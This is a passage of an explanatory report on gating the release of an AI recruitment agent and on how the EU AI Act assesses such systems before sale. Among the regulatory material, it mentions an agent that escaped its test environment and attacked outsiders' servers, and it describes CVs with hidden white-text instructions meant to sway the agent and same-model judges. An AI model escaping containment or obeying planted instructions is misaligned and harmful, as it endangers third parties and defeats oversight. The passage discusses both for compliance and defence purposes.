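On the first attempt, the agent handles 365 of the 368 applications correctly, or 99.2%, well above the 95% required for approval under Tuan and Sanyal's rule. The observed failure rate of 0.8% is also below the firm's own limit, but three failures in 368 cases are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. In another run, the agent sent a rejection email twice after a timeout, the second time without separate approval. The head of compliance refuses the release.

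According to the logs, all three wrong rejections concerned nurses with foreign licences, and the test included only four such nurses. The firm changes the mail service to accept each approval only once, and changes the agent to pass every applicant with a foreign licence to a recruiter without a recommendation. The claim now covers only applicants with domestic licences.

The firm writes 437 new applications with domestic licences, as the error budget requires, and 86 with foreign licences. It can't remove the foreign licences from the old results and declare the remaining 364 cases a pass, because that would be fitting the claim to the data. The agent makes no wrong rejections in the first group and refers every applicant in the second to a recruiter. The second result shows, at the same 98.75% confidence level, that the agent handles fewer than 5% of foreign-licence cases without referring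 them. The other criteria are also met, and the head of compliance approves the narrower release.

The narrowing shifts about 33 hours of work to recruiters if 1% of 20,000 applicants have foreign licences and each takes ten minutes. A slower decision could also put these nurses at a disadvantage, so the employer has to compare their waiting times with those of other applicants.

### Objections to gates

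A gate may reward a team for passing tests rather than for building a good agent. Using new cases for every attempt makes it harder to tune an agent to the tests, as does expanding the test set with experience. Maiorano's marketing assistant was tested on 59 scenarios at first and 133 by the end, many of them taken from problems in internal use. Its success rate fell slightly as the tests got harder, which is some evidence that the team wasn't just tuning it to them. Teams are also under less pressure to pass if a refusal is a normal result. Under *MERCI Cards*, a team that stops without releasing its system publishes a final card listing which criteria the system missed and why.

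Gates also delay useful systems, and strict ones hold back many good versions. An agent that wrongly rejects only one qualified applicant in 1,000 would fail the 437-case test about a third of the time. Looser gates hold back fewer good versions but let more bad ones through. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated a statistical gate for systems that answer questions from documents. For versions that had become worse, the gate's estimated probability of this averaged 0.64 with 200 test cases, below the 0.80 needed for an automatic block. Applying a lower threshold for human review to the same evidence consistently stopped more of these versions but gave reviewers more work. Maiorano's gate typically finished its tests in about seven minutes, so most of the delay probably comes from writing new cases and waiting for people.

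The firm can also deploy sooner by starting with a more limited release. Cuneo and colleagues work through the example of a fictional banking assistant that is approved only for development and testing at its first review. Once the assistant meets its criteria, it may prepare payments, but the client has to approve each one. Each approval covers the exact payee and amount, so changing either requires a new approval. The recruitment firm could start with an agent that only ranks applicants for one employer, then let it draft rejections, and later extend it to other employers.

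Human approval is the most common of these compromises and the one that most easily becomes a formality. A recruiter with 200 drafts to check may approve them all, and a manager facing a deadline may do the same with every "conditional" or "inconclusive" verdict. The firm can test whether recruiters are really checking by adding wrong rejections of invented applicants to the drafts and counting how many they catch. If they catch almost none, the firm should judge the agent as if it sent the emails on its own.

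## How the EU AI Act assesses an agent before it is marketed

By approving the narrower release, the head of compliance has decided only that the agent meets the firm's own criteria. If the agent is high-risk under the AI Act, it also needs a conformity assessment before the sale. The agent's purpose largely determines whether anyone outside the firm takes part in that assessment.

### Whether the agent is high-risk

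An agent can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what it is for. Under Article 6, the first applies if the agent is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. An agent that adjusts the dose on a hospital infusion pump would probably be high-risk on this basis. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act so that components used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency don't count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

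The recruitment agent takes the other route, through point 4 of Annex III, which specifically mentions filtering applications and evaluating candidates.

Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only prepare an assessment that a person then makes. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, so the firm's agent does not qualify, even though a recruiter approves every rejection. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, and ranking nurses by their CVs fits that definition. An agent that only booked interview slots would have a stronger claim to the exemption.

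A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the sale and register the system in the EU database. The 2026 amendment removed the summary of that reasoning from the database entry, which now names only the condition the provider relies on. Authorities can still ask for the full document.

### When the duties start

The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I systems by a year, to 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gained time. That is a fair description for recruitment systems, whose assessment procedure stayed the same.

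Systems already on the market before the deadline are exempt for longer. If the recruitment firm lawfully sells a first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies after the deadline without a conformity assessment, until it significantly changes the design. This gives providers a reason to sell a first copy early. For systems intended for public authorities, which could include some state-run hospitals, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Suppose instead that the firm starts selling in January 2028, so the duties apply from the first sale.

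### Who the provider is

The firm is the provider of the recruitment agent, and the employer that uses it is the deployer. An employer that built the agent for its own use would be the provider, because the Act covers first use as well as sale.

An employer that deploys an agent can later become a provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on the agent, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. It is unsettled whether the last rule covers an employer who pastes CVs into a general chatbot. If doing so changes the chatbot's intended purpose, the employer has to carry out the conformity assessment, which few employers could do. The Act derives the intended purpose from the original provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, so the developer of a chatbot advertised for screening CVs would probably keep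 this duty.

When the provider changes in this way, the amended Article 25 requires the original provider to help the new one by supplying technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one, so many providers of general assistants will probably include that restriction.

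The firm also needs a written agreement with the company that supplies its model. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. Since the amendment, a breach of these duties can lead to a fine. The firm should also use the agreement to get advance notice of model changes.

### Which procedure applies

Article 43 assigns a procedure to each kind of high-risk system.

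| High-risk system | Procedure | Is a notified body involved? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | Internal control or assessment by a notified body | The provider can choose if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise yes |
| All other Annex III uses, including recruitment | Internal control | No |
| Products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the product's own law, extended to the AI Act's requirements | Depends on the product's law |
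| Products under Annex I, Section B, such as aircraft, cars and, since July 2026, machinery | The product's own law; Article 43 doesn't apply | Depends on the product's law |

The Act requires the recruitment agent's provider to use the internal control procedure. The provider can hire an outside assessor, but the assessor's report has no special legal status and doesn't replace the provider's own assessment.

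For products in the Section A row, if the product law lets manufacturers assess themselves after applying harmonised standards, the new Article 43(3) preserves that option when they add an AI component. They must then also apply standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the option is of little use until those exist. Some commentators had concluded that every such product needs a notified body once it contains high-risk AI, because Article 6(1) covers a product only if its own law requires third-party assessment. Recital 20 of the amending regulation rules out that reading.

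### Internal control

Annex VI describes internal control in four short points. In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the whole procedure takes up less than a page. The firm has to do the following:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. This system includes its written procedures for testing the agent and handling changes.
2. It examines the technical file to assess whether the agent meets the requirements for high-risk systems. The file includes the signed test reports from the firm's second attempt at its gate.
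3. It verifies that the way it developed the agent, and its plan for monitoring the agent after the sale, match the file. For example, if the file describes a mail service that accepts each approval only once, the firm checks that the product really includes it.

Annex VI doesn't specify who in the firm must carry out these steps. The engineers who built the agent could do it, and nobody has to rerun a test. The firm therefore decides whether the assessment involves more than rereading the file.

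### Assessment by a notified body

Annex VII gives an outsider much stronger powers. If the recruitment agent came under this procedure, it would work as follows:

1. The firm applies to a notified body of its choice. It submits its technical file and the documents on its quality management system, and declares that it hasn't made the same application to another body.
2. The body assesses the quality management system and gives reasons for its decision.
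3. The body examines the technical file. Where relevant to its task, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, if appropriate through a remote connection. The test data would include the applications from the firm's failed first attempt.
4. The body can demand more evidence or further tests. If the firm's tests don't satisfy it, the body has to carry out adequate tests itself. It could, for instance, write its own applications with foreign licences.
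5. As a last resort, the body can request access to the trained model and its parameters. It must first exhaust all other reasonable means and give reasons for the request.
6. The body issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. If the training data fails the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.
7. After approval, the body audits the quality management system periodically and can test the agent again.

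The power to run new tests contributes most to verifiability, because the notified body no longer depends on the firm's choice of cases or on its logs. Access to the parameters would be harder to obtain, because the recruitment firm rents its model and does not have them. Its agreement with the supplier would have to provide for such a request. Annex VII contains no special rule for this situation.

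A certificate lasts at most four years for an Annex III system and five for an Annex I system. The notified body can renew it after a reassessment, and can suspend, restrict or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. Providers can appeal these decisions. Notified bodies must also tell one another about certificates they refuse, which makes it harder for a provider to keep applying to different bodies until one approves the system.

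### How many notified bodies there are

The amending regulation describes a conformity assessment system that is still being built, but does not state how many bodies have been designated under the Act. The European Union reports that member states were late to set up their conformity assessment frameworks. To help make up for the delay, bodies already designated under the product laws in Section A of Annex I may assess AI in those products if earlier checks covered certain requirements for independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the Annex I duties begin.

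A designation also specifies which technologies a body can assess. The amendment added a list of codes for them, and one code, AIH 0401, covers emerging technologies "including Agentic AI". A body therefore has to show that it is competent to assess agents, but the code creates no new duties for agents. It is unclear which code applies to an agent built on a language model, because such an agent also fits AIH 0301, the code for generative AI, and AIH 0401 is for systems that no other code covers.

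Article 75(1e) makes the European Commission responsible for assessing a few systems (see also recital 35). These are systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission must entrust the assessments to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly.

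The rule covers only systems that need third-party assessment under Article 43, which in practice should be mostly biometric systems. If the model's developer sold its own recruitment agent, the AI Office would supervise the agent, but the developer would still assess it by internal control.

### From assessment to sale

After the assessment, the firm signs an EU declaration of conformity for the agent. Annex V requires a name and a reference that identify the system unambiguously, and the configuration digest from the firm's logs would work well as part of that reference. The firm declares, under its sole responsibility, that the agent complies with the Act and, because it processes CVs, with EU data protection law. The declaration gives the name and function of the person who signed it. The firm must keep the declaration up to date and available to authorities for ten years.

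Unlike a certificate, the declaration has no expiry date. The firm's own gate is stricter here, since its approval does expire.

The firm then adds the CE marking. For software, this is a digital mark that users can easily reach through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. The recruitment agent's mark will have no number, so an informed buyer can tell that the provider did its own assessment.

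Before the first sale, the firm also registers itself and the agent in the EU database. The entry includes the agent's purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, the instructions for use and a copy of the declaration. An employer that is a public authority must also register its use of the agent. The entry does not have to include test results, so a rejected nurse could look up what the firm declared but not the evidence for it.

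### The model underneath

The company that supplies the language model has its own evaluation duties, but they don't include a conformity assessment. A provider of a general-purpose model must document its testing and give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Providers of open-source models are exempt from these duties unless the model poses systemic risk, meaning risk with a large-scale impact across the EU. The Act presumes that a model could have such an impact if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

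Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. It can use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but according to recital 41 of the amending regulation, following a code does not create a presumption of conformity.

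The model supplier's evaluations can't replace the firm's. A supplier may have tested thoroughly whether its model helps people build weapons and still know nothing about how the recruitment agent reads foreign licences. The model also has no declaration of conformity or CE marking that the firm could rely on in its own file.

### Research, testing and pilots before the sale

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act until the system or model goes on the market or into service. The firm can therefore run the nursing test on invented applicants without a conformity assessment. Other EU law still applies, including the GDPR if the firm uses real CVs. A separate exemption covers systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but not an agent the firm intends to sell.

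The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The staged pilot described earlier probably counts as such testing, even though recruiters decide before seeing the agent's answers. Article 60 allows it before the sale, but the firm must get the national authority's approval for a test plan, register the test and obtain the applicants' informed consent. The test can normally last up to six months, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the agent's decisions.

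The last condition is easier to meet if recruiters decide first. A pilot that breaks the conditions can count as putting the agent into service, which would require a full assessment beforehand. The firm could instead apply to a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises the trial. Every member state must have access to one by August 2027.

By late 2026, lawyers were disputing whether the exemption still applies when an agent escapes its test environment, as happened at OpenAI that July. Developers have a strong argument because the exemption covers "any" testing before release, and an unplanned escape is hardly a real-world test of the system for its intended purpose. The opposing argument is that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that a developer's intention to keep the test isolated does not protect outsiders whose servers the agent attacks.

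Two other details weaken the developers' position. The exemption ends once a model is on the market, so it may not cover tests that use a released model. Article 55 also requires providers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's development, which suggests that the Act covers some activity before release. The exemption looks secure for a contained test of an unreleased system but much less secure for a test in which the agent reaches other people's computers. Laws on hacking and data protection apply to both tests, whether or not the exemption does.

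### Self-assessment and independent assessment

The obvious objection to internal control is that the firm benefits from a favourable result. An outside assessor has less to gain from one, but can still miss the same faults as the agent or rely on records the firm has altered. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, therefore grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three separate scales:

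- **Principal:** who controls the auditor. An internal team gets 1, an outside firm paid by the provider gets 2, and an auditor appointed and paid by a third party gets 3.
- **Substrate:** whether the auditor's software shares a model, tools or hosting with the agent. A judge from the same model family can fail on the same cases.
- **Evidence:** who could have altered the records without detection. Logs the provider can edit get 1, signed logs with outside witnesses get 2, and records from attested hardware get 3.

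In Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme, the overall grade is the lowest of the grades on three scales. On the "principal" scale, they give internal control a 1 and a notified body a 3. They criticise Article 43 for ignoring the other two scales.

Both scores are too high by their own definitions. Annex VI doesn't require a separate team, so the engineers who built an agent could assess it, which would score 0. A provider chooses its notified body and normally pays it, which is closer to a 2. However, the body has legal rights of access that an ordinary contractor lacks. The criticism of Article 43 is also somewhat too strong when applied to Annex VII, because a notified body that runs its own tests creates its own evidence.

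To compare different arrangements, they calculated how often an audit would catch and report a fault that a purchasing agent had missed:

chance = (chance that the auditor reports a fault it finds) × (chance that it finds the fault)

The table gives each audit's result for whichever of four kinds of fault it handles worst. The result is zero if the records can't reveal the fault. An internal team is assumed to report 60% of what it finds, an outside firm 90% and a regulator's auditor 100%. A reviewer from the agent's own model family finds 9.9% of the faults the agent missed, one from a different vendor 50.9%, and a combination of several vendors' models and fixed checks 85.9%.

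| Auditor | Auditor's software | Records | Grade | Worst-case detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Agent's model family | Editable logs | 0 | 0% |
| Outside firm | Agent's model family | Signed and witnessed | 0 | 8.9% |
| Outside firm | Different vendor | Signed and witnessed | 2 | 45.8% |
| Internal team | Several vendors and fixed checks | Attested | 1 | 51.6% |
| Outside firm | Several vendors and fixed checks | Attested | 2 | 77.3% |
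| Regulator's auditor | Several vendors and fixed checks | Editable logs | 1 | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor | Several vendors and fixed checks | Attested | 3 | 85.9% |

The figure for the regulator's auditor is zero whatever percentages are assumed, because editable logs can hide an altered entry from any auditor. The other figures follow from assumed values, not measurements of real audits. One of those values has some empirical basis. Ghanem and Al-Bander took the figure for a different vendor from a study in which nine model judges from seven families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. The calculation leaves out false alarms. It also leaves out anything human auditors find for themselves, which could be a notified body's main contribution.

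The paper provisionally suggests the third row as the minimum for high-risk systems. In the table, a well-equipped internal team does better than this minimum despite its lower grade, but that result depends on the assumed benefit of combining several vendors' models. If the combination does no better than a single model from a different vendor on the faults that fixed checks can't settle, the internal team falls to 30.6%, which is below the minimum but still better than the outside firm that uses the agent's own model family.

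In October 2026, Taiko Toeda reran the calculations and wrote a comment challenging another of the paper's conclusions, that adding reviewers with the same weaknesses can't push the share of missed faults below a fixed floor. Toeda showed that a model with no floor fits the data equally well. With nine reviewers, the share of missed faults would be 4.64% in one model and 0.94% in the other, and only tests with three or more reviewers could show which is right. Toeda also objected that the paper compared these panels with an ideal independent reviewer that none of the paper's own grades achieves. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept both points in their revised paper.

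Shared models are a concern whatever the exact floor is. If a hidden instruction in a CV makes the recruitment agent miss an expired licence, the same instruction may also make every judge built on that model miss it.

Joel Hillier, whose company sells verification services, applied the scales to the company's own records and found a different gap. The software might have read only part of the content at 82 web addresses, in 74 cases because it stopped exactly at its size limit. A digest of such a record is correct and can carry a valid signature, but it covers only what the software read. The protocol now calls for auditors to state whether each important record is complete, which population it came from and what they excluded.

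The recruitment firm can act on much of this within internal control. Its grader is mostly a fixed program that compares databases. If the program reads the database directly rather than through the agent's tools, the firm shares little with the agent it is testing. Sending log digests to an outsider would raise the evidence grade to 2, but the overall grade would still be 1 because the firm would be judging its own product. The firm could address part of that problem by paying an outside evaluator to write and run new applications before the firm signs the declaration. This would also show whether the firm's own cases were too easy.

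Under Article 43(6), the Commission can also move recruitment and the other self-assessed uses in Annex III to assessment by notified bodies. Before doing so, it must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity. Evidence on how well internal control works will be scarce until some time after December 2027.

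## Which evidence answers which requirement of the AI Act

Under internal control, the firm itself has to judge whether its technical file shows that the agent meets Articles 9 to 15 of the Act. The firm also needs the quality management system described in Article 17. None of these articles prescribes a particular test for a recruitment agent, so the firm has to match its evidence to each requirement.

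| Requirement | What the provider must do | Evidence for the recruitment agent | What no test can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Find, evaluate and reduce risks; test against thresholds set in advance | List of hazards; the gate, registered before testing; results on 437 new applications | Whether the list is complete and the remaining risk acceptable |
| Data (Article 10) | Use relevant, representative data and look for bias | Origin of the test applications; comparison with the employer's real mix; paired CVs | Whether a hiring criterion that disadvantages a group is justified |
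| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Keep a current file with dated, signed test reports | Configuration digest; reports and logs from both attempts at the gate | Whether the model's supplier has described its model correctly |
| Logging (Article 12) | Record events automatically | Operating log, checked against the mail server's list | How carefully a recruiter considered a case |
| Information for deployers (Article 13) | State accuracy, limits and oversight measures | Instructions for use; a comprehension test with recruiters | Whether employers will follow the instructions |
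| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Stop test; wrong rejections planted among the drafts | Whether recruiters will stay attentive for years |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Reach and declare an appropriate level | Rates of wrong rejections and wrong acceptances | Which order of 28 qualified nurses is right |
| Robustness (Article 15) | Withstand errors and faults | Reruns with timeouts, reordered columns and reworded instructions | How the agent copes with faults nobody has thought of |
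| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | Resist attempts to manipulate the system | CVs with hidden instructions; forbidden tool calls | Whether a new kind of attack will work |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Follow written procedures for design, testing and changes | An audit that traces one release from its criteria to its approval | Whether staff will follow the procedures under pressure |

### Risks and thresholds

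Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. The provider has to consider known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. For example, a recruiter could misuse the recruitment agent by approving 200 rejections without reading them, or an employer could use it to hire teachers when it was designed for hiring nurses.

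Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, offer a starting point for the list of hazards. Working with a bank's compliance and software teams, they turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question concerns the risks of building on another company's model, such as updates outside the provider's control. They have not yet evaluated this toolkit in user studies. The system in their example stops at a shortlist, so the firm would need to add hazards from database changes and emails.

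The Act requires tests before the sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. It doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, but a good candidate from the firm's gate is that the agent wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of qualified applicants with domestic licences, at 98.75% confidence. Stating only "99% correct" would leave out how strong the evidence is. The firm should also be able to prove that it chose the threshold in advance, for example by giving an outsider a digest of the gate before the first run.

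The provider then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If an employer receives applications from 10,000 qualified nurses, a 1% limit allows up to 100 wrong rejections. The firm could measure how often recruiters make the same mistake without the agent, but even if they do worse, the provider still has to decide whether 100 wrong rejections are acceptable.

### Data the firm did not collect

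Article 10 covers training, validation and test data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also document where the data came from, which assumptions it made and what is missing.

The firm rents its model and does no training itself. Article 10(6) applies the data requirements only to the test data when a system is developed without training a model. Punzi and colleagues take this approach to recruitment systems that use a rented model unchanged, and their sample questions on data cover only the test set. This reading is open to dispute because the rented model was itself trained on data and may have picked up biases that affect applicants. Under either reading, the test applications are the main data the firm controls.

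Among other things, the toolkit covers which languages the CVs are in, how the provider checked any translation, who labelled the test cases, and which features of a CV the developers assumed would predict job performance. That assumption can be tested by ablation, which means removing one feature at a time and measuring how much the score changes.

Paired CVs test directly for bias. Suppose the firm runs 400 test vacancies twice, changing only one nurse's name from a common local one to a foreign-sounding one. In 14 vacancies, the change affects whether that nurse reaches the top five, and in 12 of these the nurse misses out under the foreign-sounding name. Some differences would occur anyway because the agent varies between runs, but those should favour each name equally often. Without bias, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the firm has good reason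 to suspect bias.

Other cases need a legal judgment. A criterion of five years' uninterrupted experience would disadvantage nurses who took parental leave, even if the agent applied it perfectly. Tests can measure that disadvantage, but discrimination law determines whether the job justifies it.

### What goes in the technical file

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the test procedures, the test data and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory effects. The provider must explain why those metrics suit the system. The provider must also include test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons".

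The most natural reading of "all" includes the report on the firm's first attempt at its gate, with three wrong rejections and a duplicate email. If the file covered only the second attempt, an assessor would also not know why the agent refers every foreign licence to a recruiter. The signature identifies who is responsible for a report, but an assessor still needs the logs to check it.

The July 2026 amendment simplifies the documentation duties of small, medium-sized and slightly larger firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The simplified documentation must still be based on real test results.

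The file must also describe the rented model and how the firm integrated it, which is difficult if the supplier discloses little. Punzi and colleagues note that suppliers owe firms like this one only high-level information about the model, its development and its data, while the detailed account of training methods and design choices goes to the AI Office and national authorities. They conclude that the EU's voluntary code of practice for model suppliers largely fails to give firms the missing information. A written agreement with the supplier could secure more of it, but at the time of their paper the AI Office had not published the template contract terms that the Act envisages.

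The firm could also examine an open model directly to analyse which parts of a CV influenced a score. If the model is closed, the firm depends more on tests of the whole agent, which show what the agent does but often not why it does so.

### Instructions and oversight

Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and known circumstances that could affect it. For the recruitment agent, the instructions could say that it made no wrong rejections in 437 new applications from nurses with domestic licences, and that recruiters must assess foreign licences themselves. This is more useful than "over 99% accurate", which would be misleading. The firm can test the instructions by giving them to recruiters who had no part in the project and asking what the agent does with a Norwegian licence.

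Deployers must also be able to interpret the output. The agent can write a fluent reason for every ranking, but that reason may not be what determined the result. If the reason given for a nurse's low rank is a lack of intensive-care experience, the firm can test this by adding that experience to the CV and rerunning the case several times. If the rank doesn't change, the explanation is probably wrong.

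Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Since a sent rejection can't be taken back, the recruiter must be able to intervene before the agent sends anything.

Stopping an agent is also more complicated than switching it off. In a stop test, a recruiter approves 12 rejections and presses stop after the agent sends the fifth email. The agent passes if it doesn't send a sixth, the database shows which five applicants it emailed, and it doesn't email them again after a restart.

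Recruiters may catch more of the planted wrong rejections when they know they are in a trial, so the employer should repeat that check during normal work.

### Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The firm's gate has a weakness here because its main criterion counts only wrong rejections, so an agent that never rejected anyone would pass it. The firm should add a limit on how often the agent marks unlicensed nurses as eligible, and declare both error rates in the instructions.

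Robustness covers errors and faults inside the system and in its environment, including those arising from its interactions with people and other systems. Punzi and colleagues ask whether failures in another company's system could cause errors. Their examples of evidence include version control, fallback mechanisms and monitoring for unusual outputs. The firm could test these by making the model unavailable halfway through processing a vacancy's applications and checking that recruiters receive the unfinished ones.

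For cybersecurity, the CV is an obvious route of attack. An applicant can hide an instruction in white text telling the agent to rank them first. If the firm tries 299 such CVs and the agent ignores every instruction, the firm still can't conclude that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. That bound assumes cases drawn at random from a fixed population, whereas attackers choose their next attempt after seeing what failed. The firm should report which attacks it tried and enforce the most important limits outside the model, as it does with the mail service that refuses to send unapproved rejections.

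### The LIST and RISE mapping

In December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues at the research institutes LIST in Luxembourg and RISE in Sweden published a general guide to evidence of compliance with the AI Act. They group the Act's obligations into eleven requirements. Seven come from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines: human oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The other four are quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping.

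The mapping divides these into 48 smaller requirements and lists 66 methods for verifying them. Each method is either a control, which checks that a safeguard or procedure is in place, or a test, which measures how the system behaves under specified conditions. Each method targets one or more of the data, the model, the provider's processes and the final product. For the recruitment agent, checking that the firm has a policy for labelling test CVs would be a control on processes. Attacking the finished agent with manipulated CVs would be a test of the final product.

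Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests, and none of those concerns human oversight. Manual override, for example, is classed as a control, which means an assessor confirms that a person can take over at any time. Looking at the interface may be enough for a system that produces one prediction at a time, but an agent may be halfway through sending 12 emails when a person takes over, so the assessor needs something like the stop test.

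Buscemi and colleagues applied the mapping to a system at Scania, a Swedish vehicle manufacturer, that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Some entries describe finished work, such as tests with synthetic attacks, while others are still instructions, such as to monitor network traffic for changes. The case suggests that the mapping can organise the evidence for a real product, but it doesn't show whether two assessors using it would reach the same verdict.

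The mapping needs several additions for agents. Its item closest to tool permissions is role-based access control, which grants access according to a person's role. That is too coarse for the recruitment agent, which may email only the approved text to the approved applicant. The firm has to test whether the agent uses permitted tools in forbidden ways, as well as whether it uses forbidden tools.

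Oversight also has to cover sequences of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a nurse's medical certificate and to draft an email to another applicant, but doing both could leak private information. An assessor would need to examine the whole sequence and check that the agent stops for approval before any step it can't undo.

Buscemi and colleagues designed their mapping for others to extend, so it can be adapted to agents. Evaluating agents requires repeated runs of the same case because their results vary, but none of the mapping's robustness tests explicitly requires this. Its version records focus on models and data, and should also cover prompts, tools and permissions.

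### What a presumption of conformity provides

According to the European Commission, the presumption of conformity that comes with a cited harmonised standard shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an annex to each cited standard shows which clauses correspond to which requirements. Following a standard on logging would therefore not help the firm prove accuracy. Authorities can also rebut the presumption. If complaints revealed that the agent rejected nurses with two surnames, the firm couldn't answer them just by pointing to the standard. Buscemi and colleagues add that only the Act, never a standard, determines whether a system is high-risk.

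An international standard doesn't by itself bring the presumption of conformity. Many firms already use ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI, but the Commission says the standard's goals and definitions don't match the quality management system the Act requires. It therefore requested a new standard, EN 18286.

### EN 18286 and the unfinished standards

EN 18286:2026 is the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes it as covering how organisations that provide AI systems define, implement and maintain a quality management system. The standard is mainly for providers of high-risk systems and applies to every sector.

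CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft released for comment, shows what such a quality system includes. It has clauses on verification and validation, data management, suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after the sale and serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights. Firms could add the draft's requirements to an existing quality system, as a maker of medical devices might do, instead of running a second one. The final text may differ.

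CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links this quality management standard especially to Article 17. However, the European Commission's standardisation request describes the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17, so it is unclear how much formal presumption the standard can provide. Following the standard should still make the firm's procedures easier to defend, but good procedures don't prove that this agent reads licences correctly.

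The other standards were unfinished in July 2026, when Luxembourg's standards body listed them in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

| Subject | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft, apparently in public enquiry in July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, sent to CEN members for comment in May 2026 |
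| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July 2026 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | No general draft on the July list | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft, apparently in public enquiry in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development in July 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | In development in July 2026 |
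| Framework for conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development in July 2026 |

A list by CYS, the Cypriot standards body, gives the enquiry status of the drafts on risk and cybersecurity. The risk draft had already gone to the Commission with a revised scope before the enquiry, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation.

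The gap on accuracy and robustness affects agent testing most. The July list includes drafts on evaluating computer vision and language processing, but judging by their titles, neither covers an agent that changes records and sends emails.

The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission in November to make the drafting of the standards more transparent. Transparency matters here because a cited standard makes it harder for an authority to challenge a provider.

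### What a provider can rely on meanwhile

If the firm doesn't apply harmonised standards, Annex IV requires a detailed description of the solutions it used instead, along with any other standards it applied. For the recruitment agent, that description would include the gate, the reasons for each threshold and the method for calculating the failure rate.

Published international standards can help with parts of the work. The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality, the 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, and TS 12791 covers unwanted bias in classification and regression.

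The firm can also prepare with the European drafts, but it should record which version it used. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 carried a warning that it could change without notice and should not be called a European Standard. Evidence such as complete logs and new test cases will probably remain useful whatever the final clauses require, but a file organised entirely around a draft's clause numbers may need rewriting.

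### Whether the standards will suit agents

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, doubts with good reason that the standards will adequately address the risks of agents. None of the main standards on Luxembourg's July list mentions agents in its title, and several of the hardest problems come from combining a model with tools. For instance, a standard could require a stop function without requiring anyone to test it while an agent is partway through sending a series of emails.

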